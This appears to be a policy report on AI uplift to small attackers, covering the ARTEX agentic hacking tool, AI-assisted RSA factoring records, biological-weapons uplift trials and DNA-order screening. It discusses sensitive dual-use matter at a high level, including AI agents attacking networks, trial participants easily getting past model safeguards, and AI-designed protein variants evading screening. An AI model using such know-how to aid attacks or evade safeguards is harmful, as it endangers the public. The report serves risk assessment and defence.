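The increase in consoles is clearer than their total number. Only 831 of the 8,427 consoles, about 10 per cent, had appeared by the time of the removal.

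### How close is this to a state?

Google has warned that AI gives weaker attackers the reach of a nation-state. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, provides a more exact way to judge such claims. It sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, to help AI companies decide whom to defend against. Each level corresponds to the people, time and money behind one operation. The last column is a judgement based on the ARTEX attacks known so far.

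| Level | Type of operation | Rough resources | What ARTEX supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Nearly everything |
| OC2 | Opportunistic work by professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Most of the work, against poorly maintained systems |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Much of the labour, but no insider |
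| OC4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 people from various professions, a year, up to $10 million | Some of the technical labour |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Very little |

Attackers at the upper levels have advantages that no hacking program can provide. An OC4 attacker has legal protection at home and may be able to intercept communications or recruit someone inside the target. An OC5 attacker also has methods years ahead of anything public. A criminal with ARTEX has none of these advantages and may be arrested.

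But RAND's scale measures how much an attacker can bring to bear on one target, and ARTEX has mainly increased the number of targets. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that over the past 15 years human intruders had typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. A handful of operators can therefore work on 200 organisations at once, which used to take a large staff, although many of the extra commands are surely wasted, so one installation doesn't necessarily do the work of 37 people. CrowdStrike says ARTEX lets "a small team" pursue more targets than it could by hand.

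ARTEX attacks can also be fast. The FBI reports that some took under three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, meaning an administrator's control over a system. Those are presumably among the quickest cases, and the FBI gives no average or comparison with human attackers on similar systems.

Speed and breadth help a thief more than a spy. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, a thief who tries 200 companies can expect to get into about ten. A spy who needs one ministry's files will fail 19 times out of 20, and can improve those odds only through patience, better methods or inside help.

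The evidence that ARTEX provides the other qualities of a good state operation is weak. Its agents send floods of requests that can set off alarms. The FBI notes that alarms may not help if the attackers finish before anyone responds, but a spy who hopes to stay in a network for years has to avoid setting them off at all. Meyers told Kapko that the attacks had shown nothing new apart from speed and scale. Whether ARTEX users can keep a long-term presence in a network is unknown, because the tool had been public for only about four months when the FBI issued its second notice.

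People still make the important decisions. ThreatRoundup's summary of the December notice emphasises that humans pick the targets and supervise the agents. In the Vapor Panda campaign, an operator told the agents what to look for and gave them keys and stolen material from earlier leaks. Some of the group's success may therefore be due to what it already had.

It is less clear whether ARTEX lets amateurs do the work of professionals. The FBI writes that it lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets, and its design makes this plausible. But the two users that CrowdStrike and Microsoft named are experienced state-backed groups, and the attacker in South Korea remains unknown. No published case describes a novice who used ARTEX to do something serious that they could not have done without it. Such novices may exist but be of less interest to investigators.

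For ordinary cybercrime, the answer may matter less than it seems. In the simple model of attacks, a large jump in risk has to come from newcomers, but that model leaves out how many attempts each attacker makes. If ten existing gangs can each attack 20 times as many companies as before, companies face as many attacks as they would from 200 gangs working at the old rate.

States also benefit from the tool. Vapor Panda has plenty of skilled hackers and still chose to use a free program from GitHub. ARTEX may therefore help small groups do what a state could do a few years ago without much narrowing the gap between them and states today.

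### Good practice and overstretched responders

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on computer security, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But its staff judged in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that good security practice would stop nearly all the attacks they had seen. Martin (2026) quotes them in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* as writing that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get.

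Incident responders sound less calm. "We're scrambling because we're seeing so many of these agentic adversaries," Meyers told Kapko. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes "explosive growth" in successful attacks of this kind during the first three weeks of November. McCarthy and Ramati work for Wiz, which, like CrowdStrike, sells protection against such attacks. Counts also rise as companies get better at recognising these attacks. Switzerland's government had confirmed only five attacks involving AI agents by early December, according to ThreatRoundup.

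The two views are compatible. If good practice stops 95 per cent of attempts, 100 attempts lead to five break-ins and 1,000 lead to 50. The advice is as sound as before, but responders have ten times as much work. Meyers agrees with much of the NCSC's position, since he called the situation "not hopeless" for organisations that act.

But many organisations have never managed the basics. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding systems that organisations overlook, such as supplier portals, old services still running and applications that one department built without telling the others. Organisations can't repair systems they have forgotten. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

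Security teams also have to respond faster. They could once leave an overnight alert until the next morning, but an intruder who needs three hours will have finished by then. The FBI now recommends that organisations set their systems to cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines automatically, and let staff review the decision afterwards. However, a false alarm could then cut off a hospital ward or a payment system with no staff there to stop it.

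The NCSC's reassurance may not hold for long either. Its November advice dealt with frameworks that mostly run on cheap models and exploit old faults. About a week later, the agency wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". If frontier models begin to find new faults for ordinary attackers, repairing the known ones will no longer be enough to stop nearly all attacks.

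### Withdrawing a tool after release

ARTEX was on GitHub for about ten weeks and kept spreading after it was removed. The FBI lists modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO among the ways people could still get it. Cox spoke to several people who were offering the code to anyone who wanted it. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports that by November, attackers were using a variant named AntiFox to steal access to Amazon's cloud services.

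The removal failed to bring the number of consoles down because people had already copied the code. Export controls failed to contain Phil Zimmermann's encryption program for the same reason. Although 90 per cent of the consoles appeared after 8 October, there might have been even more without the removal, and news coverage of the attacks probably attracted new users at the same time. The developer's decision to stop updates may also slow the original version's improvement.

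ARTEX left hardly any adaptation buffer, because it was available to everyone from its first day and the misuse began before most defenders had heard of it. A government could not have shown that the tool was dangerous enough to ban until it was too late for a ban to matter.

A rule that applied before release would face different problems. ARTEX came from one engineer, who had no corporate compliance department. It contains no AI model, so a law covering only the most powerful models would not apply to it. A law against publishing any hacking tool would apply, but it would also restrict the penetration testers and researchers who share such tools to find faults before criminals do.

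ARTEX can't work without a language model, so regulators could instead act through the companies that run the models. A provider can watch for signs of a break-in and close the account, which would at least force attackers to use weaker models or steal other people's accounts. Monitoring and closing accounts has no effect on an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

That leaves the targets to defend themselves. In its December notice, the FBI advises organisations to test their own networks automatically and continuously, because occasional tests by human specialists show only how well a network withstands attackers working at human speed. ARTEX was built for automated testing, so defenders will need tools very much like it.

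## Factoring RSA numbers: a record once held by research consortia

ARTEX mostly gets into networks through faults that somebody forgot to repair. An attacker who could break the encryption itself would not need such faults, but few organisations can afford the enormous amount of computing required. RSA, a widely used kind of encryption, relies on large numbers being too hard to factor. In September 2026, two engineers working with AI agents each broke the public record for factoring an RSA number. Teams of academic researchers had held the record before them.

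### How RSA works

RSA is named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who invented it in 1977. According to Oregon State University's *The RSA Function*, Clifford Cocks of British intelligence had found an equivalent scheme in 1973, but the government classified it.

Each RSA user has a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The owner can also sign a document with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Browsers use such signatures to tell a bank's website from an imitation.

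A toy version of RSA uses two small primes, say 5 and 11. The owner multiplies them and publishes the product, 55, together with the number 3. To encrypt the message 7, a sender calculates 7³ = 343, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 13. The owner raises 13 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 7, the original message.

The 27 is the private key, and the owner needed the two primes to find it. They give (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, and 27 works because 3 × 27 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40. Anyone who notices that 55 is 5 × 11 can do the same calculation, then read the owner's messages and forge the owner's signature. Real systems add padding, which is extra formatting that blocks some shortcuts, and use products of 617 digits or more. A computer can multiply the two primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them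 from a product that large on an ordinary computer.

The best public method for factoring large numbers is the number field sieve. It looks for two squares that differ by a multiple of the target. For 55 this is easy, because 55 = 8² − 3² = (8 − 3) × (8 + 3) = 5 × 11. For a large number, the program first collects billions of partial results called relations. Thousands of machines can share this stage, which is called sieving. The program then solves a huge matrix to find a combination of relations that produces the two squares. The matrix stage is harder to spread across machines because they have to keep exchanging data.

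### The challenge numbers

In March 1991 the company RSA Laboratories published a list of numbers, each the product of two primes, and invited anyone to factor them. *RSA-210 has been factored!* says the company wanted to encourage research into how hard factoring is in practice. *On the factorization of RSA-120* explains that the company threw the primes away after multiplying them, so even its employees did not know the answers. Some numbers carried prizes, such as the $75,000 that MathWorld (2005) listed for RSA-896, until the contest ended in 2007.

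Nobody uses the challenge numbers to protect messages. Factoring one shows that public methods can break a key of that size. An intelligence agency may be able to break larger keys, and would have strong reason to keep that secret.

Some RSA numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits. RSA-260 has 260 digits, or 862 bits, so it is larger than RSA-768, as John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored* points out. For the same strength, RSA keys need far more bits than the 40-bit and 128-bit keys in the 1990s dispute over export controls, because an attacker can break them without trying every possible key. Cook estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit key of the kind in that dispute.

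| Year | Size | Who | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 512 bits | A large distributed project | Hundreds of workstations for many months |
| 2009 | 768 bits | Thorsten Kleinjung and colleagues | About 2,000 core-years |
| 2020 | 829 bits | Six researchers in France and the United States | About 2,700 core-years |
| 3 September 2026 | 862 bits | Eric Lu, with Devin | About 13 GPU-years |
| 19 September 2026 | 896 bits | Stephen Weis, with Claude | About 30 GPU-years |

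A core-year is one processor core running for a year. A GPU is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, and AI companies own large numbers of them. The two units are not directly comparable. The 1999 entry comes from Shamir and Tromer's *Factoring Large Numbers with the TWIRL Device*, and the 2009 entry comes from Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*.

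The 2020 team included Nadia Heninger of the University of California San Diego, SciTechDaily reported. The same six people had factored a 795-bit number a few months earlier, which they describe in a talk, *Factoring RSA-240 and computing discrete logarithms in a 240-digit prime field* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2021). For the 829-bit number they used CADO-NFS, a free open-source program. Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) lists 2,450 core-years of computing time for sieving and 250 for the matrix. The computation ran for a few months on tens of thousands of machines around the world.

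The group had only six people, but they were among the world's leading experts on an obscure algorithm and could use a vast number of other people's computers.

### Two records in 16 days

Eric Lu works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak-language item by kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz, has the fullest summary of Lu's method. Lu started from CADO-NFS, the program behind the 2020 record, and moved its most demanding parts to GPUs. Devin agents helped write and speed up the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs.

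The sieving produced 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct, and the resulting matrix had about 656 million rows. The job took roughly two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, over three-quarters of it for sieving. Lu estimated the equivalent cost at $414,000 and thought the sieving cost about a tenth of what it would have with the best publicly known methods. Scientific American initially reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI, but Lu's later technical account described what AI agents did.

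Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit number 16 days after Lu's result. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running at once, compared with 350 for Lu. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists both 135-digit primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them together.

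A third number, the 895-bit RSA-270, was also factored in 2026. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, attributes all three factorizations to faster engineering, not to a break in the mathematics.

### Cheaper labour, expensive machines

Specialist labour is no longer the barrier it was. Few people understand both the number field sieve and GPU programming, and rewriting a large program for different chips takes a long time and a lot of testing. One engineer with AI agents did it twice, at two different companies. After more than six years without a new record, that is good evidence that something had changed.

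This result is weaker evidence about how much of the change was due to AI, because nobody gave an equally good engineer the same task without agents. GPUs had also improved a great deal since 2020, and perhaps few people had bothered to try. *cuda-mpqs* describes an open-source factoring program, written by the academics Heinrichs and Januszewski, that runs entirely on GPUs. In July 2026 the program factored the 512-bit number from 1999, although it uses an older algorithm that suits smaller numbers.

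Computing power remains a barrier. Both engineers used their employers' idle machines (for Weis, see Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Lu said the computing had no marginal cost, which is nearly true for a company that already owns the GPUs and pays only for electricity. Anyone else would have to rent them, and at about $3.50 per GPU-hour, the price implied by Lu's estimate, Weis's run would have cost over $900,000. RAND's scale allows up to $1 million for an operation by a crime syndicate, so a rich syndicate could just afford to match the record, though it would gain nothing by doing so.

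Both engineers had a company's machines to use, so neither counts as a small group here. For each record, one employee did what used to take a team of experts, which saves a lot of labour for any organisation that already has the hardware.

Factoring a very short key of 512 bits, however, has gone from a major research project to a hobby, mainly because of faster computers and free software. McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, went looking for old keys for fun. One was a 512-bit key that shipped with the Netscape browser in March 1999 and belonged to E-Certify, a Canadian certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for websites). McPherrin used Claude to sort through archived browsers for such keys, but factored this one with ordinary CADO-NFS on a desktop computer. *Cracking a 512-bit DKIM key for less than $8 in the cloud* records an even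 cheaper example, involving a key that signs email.

### Who can break a 1024-bit key?

After setting the record, Weis warned that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets. Nobody has publicly factored a key of that size, but one can estimate the work. For a number *N*, the running time of the number field sieve grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

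From 862 to 896 bits, the formula gives 2.6 times as much work. Weis used about 2.2 times as much GPU time as Lu, so the formula is a reasonable guide for small increases in length. From 896 to 1024 bits, it gives about 30 times as much work, or some 900 GPU-years. A company with 10,000 GPUs could do that in about five weeks. Renting the GPUs at Lu's price would cost about $28 million, well above the $10 million that RAND allows for a standard operation by a leading state agency. The matrix stage could raise the cost, and better software could lower it.

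That would break only one key, and the attacker would have to start again for the next. It could be worth it for a key that signs software updates for many old devices, but hardly for one person's email. Weis's warning therefore describes a capability that is spreading from a few governments to large companies but has not reached individuals. Governments may have had it for a long time. Shamir and Tromer estimated in 2003 that a purpose-built $10 million machine could do the sieving for a 1024-bit key within a year.

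Attackers may also find methods that need less computation. In September 2026 researchers forged 1024-bit RSA signatures without factoring the key, using 1,380 core-years. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "RSA"* notes that the idea dates from 2007 and works only on signatures without padding, which is not how people generally use RSA. There are exceptions. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, names privacy services run by Apple and Cloudflare as possible targets but says the attack is not very practical yet. In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, reduced the computation needed to forge 1024-bit signatures and to factor the keys, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Better methods matter more for the future than the two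 records do, because they can make estimates like the one above wrong.

The 2048-bit keys commonly used today are still far too hard to factor. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that they are about 35 billion times harder to factor than Weis's number. By that estimate, a million GPUs would need about a million years.

### Retiring weak keys

Governments can deal with this threat without knowing who has GPUs or AI agents, because standards bodies can tell everyone to stop using keys that are becoming too short. They did so with 1024-bit keys long before the records of 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) told federal agencies to stop signing with keys of that length after 2013. Browser makers enforced a similar rule for websites by refusing to trust certificates with short keys. The rule needed few inspectors because site owners who ignored it would have lost visitors.

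This is an example of resilience. Controlling access to AI would have achieved much less here, because the algorithm and the software were already public and agents from two competing companies could adapt them.

Retiring the keys early also gave the web an adaptation buffer of more than twelve years, whereas ARTEX left almost none. Factoring is unusual in that people can measure how the danger is growing. Each challenge number factored shows roughly how far off factoring the next key size is, so a standards body can set a retirement date well before then.

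NIST's current plan, report IR 8547, goes further. According to *Is RSA broken?*, NIST will deprecate RSA at today's common key size in 2030 and disallow RSA altogether in 2035. Organisations may still use a deprecated method, but they accept some risk by doing so. NIST chose these dates because of quantum computers, which could in theory factor large numbers quickly, but moving off RSA would also protect against any faster method that AI finds for ordinary computers.

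The replacements need watching too. Several of them, including the key-exchange method ML-KEM, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In late November 2026 cryptographers were assessing a new result from Anthropic about lattice cryptography. Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'*, reports that Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT does not expect it to threaten today's encryption, and that a US government source called it theoretical. CIRG, a panel that 21 cryptographers had formed to tell real breaks from false alarms, published an initial assessment. Rumours that RSA had been broken were already circulating.

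### Old keys that stay in use

People are slow to replace keys even when everyone knows the keys are weak. Researchers factored a 512-bit number within months of E-Certify's key appearing in Netscape in 1999, yet Netscape did not remove the key until 2002. Email-signing keys can stay in use even longer, because an administrator sets one up once and mail keeps arriving even if the key is weak. Some people even defended short keys, arguing that if anyone could forge a signature, the sender could deny having written a leaked email.

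Equipment is a bigger problem. A manufacturer may have built the public key for checking updates into a device's permanent memory, so that replacing the key means replacing the device. Both ends of a connection also have to support a new method before either can rely on it. The new keys and signatures are also larger, which is awkward for small devices and slow networks. A signature made with ML-DSA, one of NIST's replacements, takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 256 for a 2048-bit RSA signature.

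Replacing a key also doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied. If an attacker recorded a conversation protected only by a 1024-bit key, they can still factor that key when it becomes cheaper to do so, even if the owner has stopped using it.

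## Biological weapons: trials with novices and the screening of DNA orders

A full demonstration of a biological weapon would be an attack, so biology has no public record like the one for factoring RSA numbers. Researchers instead ask amateurs to write plans, solve problems on a computer or do harmless laboratory work. They usually compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. The trials' results conflict, and the most careful trial tested models from mid-2025.

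### A weapon that can multiply

Unlike a bomb, an infectious disease can spread to people the attacker never came near, so the harm need not depend on how much material a small group can make. For this reason, Bostrom considered a pathogen more dangerous to civilisation than a home-made nuclear device. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays from Brookings, also singles out biological weapons as a particularly worrying misuse of AI.

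Work on biological weapons is also hard to detect from outside. Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan, points out that biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive facilities that make other weapons easier to control. Much of the equipment and training needed is also used to make medicines. Governments have never agreed on a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

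Officials and experts take the threat seriously. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports an October warning from Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks within five years above 10 per cent, even with practical countermeasures. That figure includes cyberattacks and counts a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, so it can't be read as the chance of an engineered plague. Many scientists, however, think existing precautions are adequate, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026).

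A language model can help with some stages of an attack much more than others. The stages below loosely follow those in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The other two columns are judgements.

| Stage | What information can supply | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to make | Nearly everything | A realistic view of one's own abilities |
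| Obtaining materials | Some guidance | The materials themselves, often from a supplier who may ask questions |
| Production | Instructions, and help when something fails | Equipment, time and practice |
| Preparation and release | General principles | Equipment, and testing that is hard to do in secret |
| Staying safe and unnoticed | Advice | Protective equipment and discipline |

Aum Shinrikyo failed at more than one of these stages. Chan considers dispersal a key bottleneck and worries that AI could help with it too.

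### Plans on paper

The cheapest trials ask participants only for a written plan. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest ran an early one at RAND, published in 2024. They randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a fictional biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and experts judged how workable the plans were. According to Gupta and colleagues, the difference between the two groups was not significant, with a p-value of 0.64. This means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64 per cent of the time. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and its models dated from the summer of 2023.

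Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial at Amazon, using one of the company's models before its release. The trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had 527 participants, of whom 139 worked on biology. Each of the 139 had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. One group of 45 planned with a search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Another 45 had only the search engine, and 49 had the model from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

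The experts found no "material uplift" in biology, which showed the least uplift of the four fields, though they rated 19 per cent of the AI-assisted biology plans as reflecting expert-level instruction. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, and Amazon retrained the model before wider release.

"Material" was a demanding standard, however. An improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the scale (ten percentage points for a probability), and appear in both new and revised plans. When the experts' estimates were averaged separately for each panel and type of plan, the lowest average chance of an assisted biology plan causing mass casualties was about 2.6 per cent. If the model had doubled that chance from 1.3 per cent, the increase would not have counted as material. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a large improvement in amateurs'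 plans, but little evidence about a small one. Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the probabilities are also opinions.

The comparison group matters as much as the threshold. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial from this autumn in which the novices in the comparison group used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, rather than only a search engine. This is a sensible way to test whether releasing one more model adds to the danger. But if every company compares its model with the last one released, each release can look harmless while the total help available keeps growing. Reflection's result was not statistically significant, and the company has only recently begun laboratory trials.

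### Eight weeks at the bench

The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 used the internet without AI.

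The tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants had to measure liquids accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus that does not cause disease, and measure genetic material. They were given a goal for each task but not taught how to reach it, and they had to choose their supplies from an inventory that also listed things they didn't need.

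The main outcome was success at all three core tasks (the cells, the DNA and the virus). Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between those rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants can swing a result based on so few successes.

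Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates than they observed: 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the observed rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group did have some advantages on individual tasks. With AI, 68.8 per cent of participants kept their cells alive to the required standard, compared with 55.3 per cent without it, and those with AI did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis done after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests that AI helped modestly, but it may not have helped at all.

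Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Those with AI considered AI less useful by week eight than they had in week two, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

Experts and practised forecasters had expected more, predicting success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the trial, reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat afterwards. The trial cost $1.9 million, and companies released four new frontier models while it ran.

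### Answers on a screen

Trials without any bench work have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio gave novices eight sets of computer-based problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47, who could program, typically did one coding task each, either with AI or with only the internet. The models were again mostly from mid-2025.

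With AI, novices' share of correct answers rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times as many. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This is a large effect, but the assisted novices were still wrong most of the time on very hard questions.

Novices using AI models beat experts working without AI on three of the four question sets that had an expert score. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this doesn't show that the novices had reached expert level. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, which suggests that the novices ignored good advice or asked poor questions.

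AI gave no advantage on one set of tasks, for which Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored 0.58, and the group with AI scored 0.53. Much of the models' benefit on other tasks may have come from helping participants find the right source.

Nearly 90 per cent of the participants with access to AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The safeguards have changed since then, and the participants were answering test questions, which a filter may reasonably restrict less than a request for a weapon.

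### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

AI can supply knowledge, but novices still need manual skill, which partly explains their poor laboratory results. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a second reason. Their team at SecureBio and RAND went back to Active Site's chat records and lab notebooks and looked at the DNA task, which began with choosing the right pieces from a list, a step that needs no manual skill.

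In the original count, 56 people in the AI group asked for the right pieces, and only 12 of them (21 per cent) succeeded. But many of the 56 also asked for several wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 per cent. Some of the others would no doubt have failed anyway, but the models had often given bad advice, a fault that newer models can correct.

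The same team tested models from 2026 and found that they no longer made several of the mistakes and coped better with badly worded questions. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect that future trials could find more uplift. But EconoTimes reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

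Hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than people assume. Tacit knowledge ranges from using a pipette to diagnosing a failure nobody has described. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that an unsupervised beginner can learn to use a pipette in weeks, while learning to diagnose such failures takes years. The cell task fits their view, since more than half the novices managed it without AI, but the rest of the sequence fits it less well.

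The user's training probably matters too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and notice a wrong answer.<br>

If *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) is right about this, trials that recruit only beginners miss some of the people who would benefit most.

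### What a null result can rule out

Active Site's trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues think it probably rules out an average improvement of more than about 2.6 times on a typical task. It can't rule out smaller effects that would still matter. For example, the trial would most likely have missed an AI-driven rise in the success rate from 6 to 9 per cent, which would increase the number of capable people by half in the simple model of attacks.

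A trial of uplift also measures how much AI raises beginners' success rate, but the danger depends on the success rate itself. Five beginners completed all three core tasks using only the internet. That is a small share but well above zero, and it would be just as worrying if AI had added nothing.

None of the five had built a dangerous virus or come close to an attack. They were paid to work legally in a laboratory equipped by somebody else, and they never had to combine the separate tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain the materials and work in secret, but could also spend a year on the work, learn to use the models properly or recruit a biologist. METR warns that trials may understate what a model can do in the real world for reasons like these, and notes that 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to check.

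Estimating the probability of an attack from any of these results requires further assumptions about motives, materials and detection. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), a University of Virginia researcher with long experience in biodefence, examines how far the existing tests are from providing such an estimate.

### Anthropic's decision to act without proof

Companies have to decide on safeguards before the evidence is conclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which included tighter security against theft of the model and filters to block help with biological and similar weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require these protections, but said it could no longer rule this out.

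One reason was a trial in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift and contributed to the decision, but that studies of this kind had extremely small samples, perhaps eight to ten people. Such evidence would be weak proof of danger, but it is a better basis for a precaution because a company can loosen a filter later and can't undo an attack.

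Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it said this was much less clear than before. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

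The company's latest published exercise tested trained scientists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results. Participants had 16 hours to produce a research report with Mythos 5.2. One scenario was about viruses that infect bacteria, and another was about rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the reports made with Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model.

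Those figures are opinions, not measured comparisons with similar teams that worked without AI. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small changes to existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model remained below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed but complained that the company had not said what score would have changed its conclusion.

In a critique of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outside organisations, run larger human trials and commission independent assessments. The request is reasonable because Anthropic is judging a product it wants to sell. Still, the company is more cautious about novices than the published trials require. It treats its strongest models as able to help people with basic training, and offers the versions with fewer biology safeguards only to approved organisations.

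### Checking orders for DNA

A check on materials works even when an attacker avoids one model's filters by using another model or no model at all. Laboratories routinely buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order, and these suppliers can check both the order and the buyer before shipping.

Software first compares the ordered DNA sequence with databases of toxin genes and genes from dangerous organisms. If it finds a close match, a specialist reviews the order, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones and false alarms are common. The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether the institution exists and whether it would plausibly do the work. A university laboratory studying a disease may have a good reason to order a sequence when a stranger with a home address does not. Many large suppliers follow common rules through the International Gene Synthesis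 Consortium, an industry body formed in 2009.

AI can weaken the first of these checks. Proteins with quite different sequences can have similar shapes and functions, and AI design tools are good at finding such alternatives. In a Microsoft-led study published in Science in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used such tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern on a computer. They ran the more than 70,000 resulting variants through four screening programs, and some of the programs missed many of the variants.

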